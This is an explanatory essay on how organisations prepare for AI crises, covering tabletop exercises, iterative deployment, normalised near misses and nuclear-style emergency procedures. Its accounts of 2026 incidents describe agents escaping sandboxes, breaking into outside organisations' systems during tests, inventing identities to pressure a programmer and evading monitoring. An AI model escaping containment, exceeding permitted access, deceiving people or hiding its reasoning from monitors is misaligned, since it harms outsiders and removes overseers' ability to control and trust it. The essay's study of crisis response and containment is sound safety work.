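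In a later experiment, the group tried to teach the general skill directly. Twelve pilots learned a four-step routine for surprises: calm down, call out the basic readings, form a hypothesis, then make and carry out a plan. In surprising scenarios, they made better decisions than a control group, but their immediate responses were worse, partly because some prioritized the routine over flying the aircraft. Weaker immediate responses should matter less in an AI crisis that lasts for hours.

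### How AI crisis exercises work

In a tabletop exercise, people play roles in an imagined crisis and talk through what they would do. RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, bases its exercise on its scenario AI 2027 (*About Us*).

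| | RAND's Day After exercises | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 10 to 16, mainly officials, former officials and analysts | Usually 8 to 12, many of them working in AI or training to | 8 to 14, including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists |
| Main roles | Senior US security officials | The US, China and two technology companies | Governments, an AI company and the AI itself |
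| Who decides what the AI does | The scenario's writers | The facilitator and dice | A player, with dice setting the AI's values |
| Length | 2 hours | About 4.5 hours on average | About 4 hours |
| Evidence of what people learned | Notes on what players discussed and said they needed | Reflections of three facilitators | Impressions of organisers and players |

### What RAND's players asked for

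In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

Players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

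The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested this exercise. Blame was indeed hard to assign, since OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own only a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. But RAND's players had thought mainly about China, terrorists and a rogue AI, not an American company that had lost track of its own test. Identifying the attacker is also hard in many ordinary cyberattacks, so a security specialist could have predicted this difficulty without a game.

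Players' requests depend partly on the script. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company says it already has it. According to Rich Girven of RAND, players in that scenario wanted a credible way to verify technical claims. After a scenario about viruses, also in *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed better biological surveillance. Requests that recur under different scripts are more informative. Players facing the cyberattack and players facing the race with China both wanted the government to be able to analyse AI threats quickly.

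*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that international negotiations were too slow for the simulated crisis and that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. The Hugging Face incident supports the point about information, since most of what outsiders know about decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

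Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". That is a sensible aim, but running a scenario more times can't show that the AI in it behaves realistically.

### When a person plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew and cared about AI risks. But the rules gave each team ways to win, and any disaster was imaginary, so the result is only weak evidence about what a real company would do.

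In the AI Futures Project's crisis simulation, a person plays the AI. Steven Adler describes taking that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Dice determined the AI's values: it was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler could act out those values but noted that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a later version in which a facilitator called "Reality" rules on disputed actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

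A human player's idea of an AI's aims may be wrong in ways that nobody at the table can detect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. If a player had proposed this motive, it might well have seemed unrealistic.

A simulation's outcome also depends on its starting assumptions. A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises reported that humans won easily when the US government was unusually cautious and competent, but that the AIs won easily when China was the cautious power. The same participant reasonably doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game.

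### When a game is a good guide to reality

Role play can predict some human decisions. In 2002 Kesten Green compared ways of forecasting what people had done in six real conflicts. People using unaided judgment were right 28 percent of the time and game theorists 37 percent, but forecasts from groups that acted out the conflicts were right 64 percent of the time. This supports using exercises to explore how officials or companies might react to each other. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict what an AI would do, because a student can probably imitate a negotiator better than anyone can imitate an unfamiliar model.

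An umpire's expectations can also shape a game among people. Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval officer, recalled that when his navy rehearsed its 1942 attack on Midway, two of its aircraft carriers were sunk by rolls of the dice, and the umpire overruled the result. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. Historians distrust parts of Fuchida's memoir, but umpires do face the temptation to overrule unwelcome results. *Midway to Milliseconds*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that decisions about funding American war games have become a way of reinforcing comfortable assumptions.

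Agreement between a game and a forecast can also be circular. The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises when it wrote AI 2027, and then used that scenario as the starting point for its exercise. Later games that resemble the forecast therefore provide little independent support for it.

### Can a vivid game leave false expectations?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed large changes in players' beliefs, and their own views changed too. Teams playing China tended to take AI safety seriously, and over the years the facilitators became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But 28 of the 43 games took place in Britain or the United States, and the players were mostly from Europe and North America. The facilitators saw how these players imagine Chinese leaders, which is poor evidence of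 how Chinese leaders would behave.

The paper discloses many of its biases. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study, and they had completed a record form for only 17 of the games. People who knew these limits still let the games influence their view of a major political question.

Simulations may make players more likely to misjudge real events. Designers write scenarios to be coherent, which makes them convincing even when they are unrealistic. Someone who has watched an imaginary AI plot against humanity may later be too quick to suspect plotting when a real agent behaves oddly, because an invented case can come to mind as easily as a real one.

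But a game only has to improve on what players would otherwise have believed. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, to show players that it could surprise them. To their dismay, the faster pace proved more accurate than they had thought. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players often arrived somewhat confident in their forecasts and came to appreciate how uncertain the future was. A game that makes players less sure of any single scenario does less harm if its own scenario is wrong.

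### What a team can learn from the wrong scenario

The best argument for these exercises is that even if the scenario is wrong, teams can learn who makes each decision, whom to call and how to change their minds. An exercise about almost any runaway agent, even one that got the agent's motive wrong, could have shown OpenAI that its leaders weren't hearing what staff knew and that nobody had clear authority to stop a test.

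This benefit depends on the right people taking part. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts can help identify what a government lacks, but their practice does little to prepare the officials who would be on duty. Players also said they wanted a private channel to China, but a game among Americans can't create one.

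RAND's format gives people some practice at revising their views, because the second turn introduces new facts and the facilitator then asks players to reconsider their first-turn decisions. But players who expect a twist, like pilots who know that an engine is about to fail, have a warning they wouldn't get in a real crisis. The experiments with pilots suggest varying the exercise so that the first diagnosis is sometimes right and the alarm sometimes false.

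ARI argues that good war games give leaders "the muscle memory of command", but only if they play often and act on the lessons. Players' enthusiasm doesn't show whether they have developed it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence on players. These could show that players had changed their minds, but not that they would handle a crisis better.

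A more direct test would copy the pilot experiment. Organisers could randomly assign teams to varied exercises or ordinary briefings, then give them all the same unfamiliar problem. Records of a real incident would suit this test because they don't depend on guesses about what an AI would do. Teams could receive the alert that OpenAI's staff saw on June 27, with the details disguised, and decide whether to stop the test. Organisers would have to include alerts that had proved harmless, because otherwise teams could get a perfect score by stopping every test.

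## Does releasing weaker AI systems first prepare people for a crisis?

People can learn things from a real failure that no scenario writer would have thought of. AI companies can get such lessons early through iterative deployment, or releasing successively stronger AI systems so that developers and society learn from each. OpenAI has long defended this policy by arguing that small failures will come before large ones and help people prepare.

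### The case for small failures

In a 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that planning without experience was very hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It expected that releasing weaker systems first would provide that experience, leave fewer situations in which people have "one shot to get it right", and give governments time to write rules. OpenAI said it would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good.

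In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. At the time it expected powerful AI to arrive in one leap, so it could only practice for that by being careful with weak systems. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a later statement in which OpenAI instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. As The Decoder suggests, the view also suits a company that sells AI products.

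OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example from an internal trial of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of their sandbox. In one test, this model spent an hour finding a way out so that it could post its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. It then restored limited access.

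In Kahneman and Klein's terms, each release gives people real cases with feedback, so the first dangerous system won't be the first case they have seen. A simple formula shows what this argument depends on. Let k be the number of milder failures that come before the first serious one, d the chance that people notice each of them, and h the chance that they act on one they have noticed. The chance of at least one useful warning is

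W = 1 − (1 − d·h)ᵏ

Suppose five milder failures come first, and people have a 50 percent chance of noticing each one and a 50 percent chance of acting on each one they notice. The chance that at least one serves as a useful warning is 76 percent. If people act on only a quarter of the failures they notice, it falls to 49 percent. If no milder failure comes first, it is zero, however alert people are. The first two figures are optimistic, because a gap in monitoring that hides one failure will probably hide the next.

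### What if the first real case is the serious one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that experience with weak systems will not be enough preparation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish between AI development before and after a system becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers can correct their mistakes before that point, but afterward their methods have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they have tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't reach for repairs after launch.

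The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one, which will already have changed the world. If he is right, people should see somewhat milder versions of a dangerous failure before the worst one.

Many small failures occurred before the summer of 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use, and METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests. This supports Christiano's view of how failures develop, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because none of the models involved could have stopped people from switching it off.

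Steady improvement can also have sudden consequences. The model that escaped to post its results was more persistent than its predecessors, which was enough to get it past a barrier that had stopped them all.

### How harmless failures create false confidence

If small failures come first, people may take them as evidence that the danger is small. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft. In one version the mission went well, in another the craft developed a fault and survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position, and in a third the craft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the loss.

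In a second experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a coming dust storm or wait. Of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms, 75 percent chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of those who did not know this. Because the experimenters had told both groups the odds of damage, the earlier storms added little evidence about how tough the rover was. Without those odds, its past survival could have justified some difference between the groups.

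In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions if they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened.

NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how its engineers came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the seals, but in 1981 engineers found that it had burned one on the shuttle's second flight. The shuttle had returned safely, and tests suggested that a seal could survive worse, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights brought more damage, they accepted that too. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

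Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before it. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

The shuttle's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely. That record could rule out a very high risk of disaster, but not a lower risk that most people would still consider unacceptable. If every flight had carried a 12 percent risk, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

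NASA still had the habit after Challenger. Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft since the first flight, and staff came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and another seven people died.

### The test escapes of 2026

OpenAI made its announcement about Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection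 open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case on August 5, and according to Shepparton News, Meta also blamed an error by Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another case from an Irregular test, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before. Three companies had therefore run into much the same problem with the same partner.

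The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press a programmer into accepting harmful code, but the programmer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

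AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its experience with weaker systems, which had caused no harm, had supported a rule that was no longer safe. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, except that the shuttle's design had hardly changed between flights, while AISI was testing much stronger models.

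Google's response shows how easily a near miss can be mistaken for a success. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July that its model had broken into real companies' systems in three cases. It did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

A model that stops an attack by itself once may not do so again. One of Anthropic's research models had also stopped when it realised its target was real, and in July Anthropic listed this among its reasons for cautious optimism. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same record, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good behaviour may have been luck.

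### Why tests gave so little warning

Iterative deployment also assumes that people can see how a model behaves before they trust it with more. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Models may behave differently when they think they are in a test, and these incidents show how hard it is to find out what a model thinks.

In July Anthropic accepted the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, but it later concluded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that its targets were real, and clearer evidence did not meaningfully change its actions until the proof was unambiguous. When questioned afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

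Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they believed it was real.

Monitoring may become harder as models improve. Fortune (2026) reports that the written reasoning of Astra, the model OpenAI introduced that autumn, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If so, d in the formula above would fall just as failures become more serious.

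### Were later failures caught sooner?

Disclosures came quickly after July, but many described older failures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports cases going back to the previous October. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. How long each organisation took to notice a failure is a better test of learning than how quickly disclosures came.

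| Failure | Began | Time before the organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest known break-in | January | About seven months |
| OpenAI's second escape before the Hugging Face attack | July 8 | 11 days |
| AISI's test | July 25 | Three days |
| An escape during training at OpenAI | September 20 | 15 minutes |

The trend toward faster discovery is encouraging, but it partly reflects which failures have been found so far. A failure in September that took seven months to discover would still be unknown, so the recent cases on the list are bound to be ones that people found quickly.

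The September case is still good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had improved. According to OpenAI, an agent got around its network limits and reached an outside chatbot. Software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff began reviewing it three minutes later. But they took about two and a half hours to end the run, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports a kill switch failure.

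The public still learned of other failures from outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German website. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

### Did people learn, or only procedures?

Most of the known changes are to procedures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that blocks an attempted escape as it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep tests off the internet by default, verify this before every test, and confirm that each task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model falsely told that it has no connection may be more likely to treat real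 systems as part of the exercise. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is introducing live monitoring. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected incident, and the company has set deadlines of six or 12 business days for publishing all but the more complex cases.

These changes should help even if nobody's intuition has improved. But they address the failures that prompted them, and earlier reforms had missed the next problem. Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but it paid too little attention to tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack that a persistent model might break out of a sandbox. It had built a monitor for employees' use of one such model, but the people running its hacking tests don't seem to have learned the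 same lesson.

There is less evidence that individuals learned. Anthropic decided to search its own records within two days of OpenAI's announcement, which shows that people can act on someone else's failure. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use for longer. No organisation has published a measure of whether its staff now judge such warnings better.

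Companies can give their staff more cases without waiting for accidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly. Like most of the failures of 2026, this lesson came from training and testing, not from public release. That year's experience therefore supports closely watched use of weaker systems more than selling them to everyone. It also shows that outsiders who never agreed to take part can be harmed while a developer learns.

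Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan for companies to share incident reports, modelled on the system American aviation staff use to report safety problems to NASA. The plan gives companies that report no formal legal protection, which may discourage them from disclosing near misses that nobody else has noticed.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents, some from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That total is less surprising given how many tests can be run, since 5 percent of 400,000 test runs would be 20,000. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that week. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the second pause in three months.

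Some people at OpenAI told Mills they expected future incidents to be milder than the Hugging Face attack, while other executives and researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour. Tens of thousands of cases would give reviewers ample practice in recognising dangerous ones. But most of the cases did no known harm, so reviewers may just get used to them unless they also learn which ones came close to disaster.

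## What should guide a decision when there are no earlier cases to recognise?

Small failures can give people practice, but some crises will still be unlike anything they have seen. In those crises, people need a way to decide that doesn't depend on recognising the situation. Nuclear engineers looked for one after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Acting before anyone has a diagnosis

Before 1979, nuclear plant operators had to work out the cause of an accident to know which procedure to follow (Lochbaum, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, 2016). The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) describes how engineers listed the single faults that could start an accident and wrote a procedure for each. Operators who misidentified the fault followed the wrong instructions, and there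 might be no instructions for a combination of faults.

The newer, symptom-based procedures start from the plant's condition. Operators check a short list of vital functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core, and restore any that has gone outside its limits, whatever the cause. Faults can combine in countless ways, but the plant can be in only a limited number of states that call for different actions. The first actions only have to protect the plant until someone has worked out what happened, so they need not be the best ones.

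At Three Mile Island, a procedure of this kind could have led the crew to ask whether the water around the core was close to boiling. It was boiling within six minutes, which was reason enough to keep injecting water regardless of the pressurizer reading.

The IAEA also describes an arrangement in one country that guards against fixation. The operators follow the procedure for the fault they think they have, while an adviser watches the plant's overall state. If that state crosses certain limits, the adviser orders them to switch to a procedure based on the plant's condition.

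These procedures can fail too. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that different accidents can produce similar symptoms and so confuse operators. Procedures also need working equipment. At Fukushima in 2011, after a tsunami cut the power, workers with such guidelines could not save three reactor cores. A later survey found that only 47 percent of American plants had controls requiring staff to keep their severe accident guidelines up to date. At one plant in Tennessee, the guidelines required operators to switch on hydrogen-removal equipment that the owner had stopped maintaining.

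### Vital functions for an AI system

Nobody has an agreed list of vital functions for AI. The one below is a suggestion.

| Function to protect | Sign that it is outside its limits | Action that needs no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the system | A stop command fails | Cut off the machines it runs on |
| It reaches only permitted systems | An unexpected outside connection | Block outgoing traffic and revoke its passwords |
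| People can see what it does | Missing or altered records | Freeze its tasks and copy the remaining records |
| People know which version is running, and where | An unexplained copy or change | Return to an earlier version known to be safe |

Most of these actions are established security practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends isolating a suspect agent and preserving the evidence before looking for the cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds steps that only an AI provider can take, such as restoring an earlier version of the model. Gruetzemacher (2026) likewise divides the response to a loss of control into containing the AI and neutralising the threat.

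On June 27, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using an internal service to move through the research network. Under the second row of the table, that alone was a reason to cut the agents' access, whatever they were trying to do. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends tests automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

The comparison with a reactor has limits. Engineers know that a reactor is safe when it has shut down and water covers the fuel. Switching off an AI system, however, may be dangerous if a hospital depends on it, or useless if a copy is running elsewhere. A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under observation, so normal readings are weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a reactor.

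### Decisions made in advance

Committing in advance lets people decide before a deadline or a rival's product launch can influence them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

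In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. That doubt was enough for the framework to apply, without proof that the model was dangerous. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI attributes the pause to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear how much the framework contributed.

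Companies can also abandon a commitment when it becomes burdensome. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

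Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace of AI development. This is a serious argument, but a company with competitors could make it in almost any crisis. A commitment to pause that can be set aside for this reason offers little guidance when pausing would hurt the company most.

Some safety commitments are too vague or too old to help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to developing incident procedures, but its policy at the time did not describe any. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models approached thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. According to Smith and colleagues, players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

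Narrow commitments are probably easier to keep. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts may set work back a few hours, while an open-ended halt could make a company lose its lead.

### Small steps that people can undo

A team with no earlier cases can create some by testing small, reversible changes. It writes down what each explanation of the problem predicts, then makes the change and sees what happens. The trainee anaesthetists who solved the simulated breathing problem worked much like this, taking several steps to test each diagnosis.

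After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped much of the work in which models could run code, then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs showed how the model behaved.

A standard approximation indicates how much reassurance such trials can give. If n independent trials produce no failure, then with 95 percent confidence the true failure rate is below about

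3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But that could still mean up to 1,000 failures if the system then runs 100,000 times. Small trials also miss dangers that appear only at full scale. For example, testing one agent alone can't show what happens when many agents exchange notes. And some steps can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

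### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem helps a team criticise a plan it is about to adopt. Klein's method has five steps:

1. The team goes over the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed disastrously.
3. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the leader, until the group has recorded them all.
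5. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, people assume the plan has already failed, so they can show how clever they are by finding faults without seeming disloyal. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project. A previously silent team member pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

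The research is thin. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Klein later wrote that this improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the experiment didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. That increase is reasonable if the solutions work, but the study did not measure whether the plan had improved.

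A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is more relevant to new situations. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that used a premortem listed more risks that judges considered both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious risks that the people running the real project had missed.

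EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US government nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site and was also enthusiastic about the method. This was a review by practitioners, not a controlled experiment.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may weaken a plan by trying in vain to remove all risk. To prevent leaks, they kept no written record. A company that did the same would lose the evidence it needs to judge the decision fairly later. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that a premortem would probably improve a plan but not make people abandon it, so a team should choose between plans in some other way.

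### Keeping the first impression from taking over

In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a way for groups to delay forming an overall impression of a decision. The group first picks the few questions that matter most. People then use facts to answer and score each question separately. The group discusses the decision as a whole only after every score is in, and members may then use their intuition.

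Kahneman had tried this in the Israeli army, when he redesigned the interview for recruits. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. The scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive rating did as well as the sum of the scores. Hiring research has also found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.42 and 0.19, respectively.

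Interviewers know roughly which traits matter, but a team in a new crisis may leave out the decisive question, and its scores may make guesses look like measurements. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that everyone should write down a conclusion before the discussion begins, a simpler precaution that takes only minutes. When people guess separately how many coins are in a jar, their errors partly cancel out, but if they hear one another's guesses, the first guess influences the rest.

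Comparing a new situation with several past cases can also weaken a first impression. In the Cuban missile crisis, each adviser tended to cite a single favourite case, such as Pearl Harbor. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) instead asked experts to list as many similar cases as they could, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator then used a rule to derive the forecast from their answers.

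Green and Armstrong tested this method, called structured analogies, on eight real conflicts. Forecasts made with it were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for unaided experts. Experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, though these experts may have known more to begin with. The method suits questions about how a government or a rival company will react. There may be no similar cases for an AI model's behaviour, and a list of poor comparisons could mislead.

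A newcomer can help correct a wrong diagnosis because they have no first impression to give up. In a 1984 analysis of 99 simulated nuclear emergencies, David Woods found that crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their wrong diagnoses, which only outsiders corrected. Assigning a team member to object is a weaker remedy. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who genuinely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate.

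The original team can pass its diagnosis on to the newcomer by briefing them, so it should hand over the records first and explain its view later.

### Simple rules and statistical formulas

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can beat complex analysis when data are scarce. One of his favourite examples is dividing money equally among all available investments. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven datasets, and none was consistently better. They calculated that with 25 investments, a standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division. A complex method has to estimate many quantities, and when there are few cases, chance variation distorts those estimates.

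Gigerenzer does not claim that simple rules work everywhere. They have to suit the environment, which is hard to check in a new crisis. But a team can sometimes choose a rule by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that p is the chance that an alert is real, L is the harm if staff ignore a real one, and c is the cost of a needless pause. If a pause prevents the harm, staff should pause when

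p > c / (c + L)

If ignoring a real attack does 99 times as much harm as pausing needlessly, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 percent. They don't need to know whether it is 5 percent or 50. If alerts are frequent, the harm from needless pauses adds up, and staff may then look for reasons to dismiss alerts.

A statistical formula would need much more. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using one:

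- People must be confident that its list of signs is adequate.
- The outcome it predicts must be reliable and measurable.
- There must be a body of similar cases.
- The benefits must justify the cost.
- Changing conditions must be unlikely to make it obsolete.

In an unprecedented crisis, nobody can test whether the list of signs is adequate, because there are no similar cases to test it on. It may take months to learn whether restarting a model was safe, and a new model may soon make the formula obsolete. The formula's benefits might outweigh its drawbacks, but that alone doesn't justify relying on it.

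Formulas still work for routine parts of the job, such as sorting thousands of alerts. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise the formulas even there, but warn that supervisors become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

### Klein's objection

Klein's complaint about checklists applies to most of these methods. Someone has to foresee a type of situation to write a procedure for it, and an operator has to judge whether the procedure applies. Deliberation also needs intuition, because reasons for an imagined failure, similar past cases and ideas for a test usually come to mind without conscious reasoning.

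*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested how far procedures can replace operators' understanding. Up to 11 crews at each of two nuclear plants faced two difficult emergencies in training simulators, giving 38 cases. All the crews had detailed written procedures of the kind introduced after Three Mile Island.

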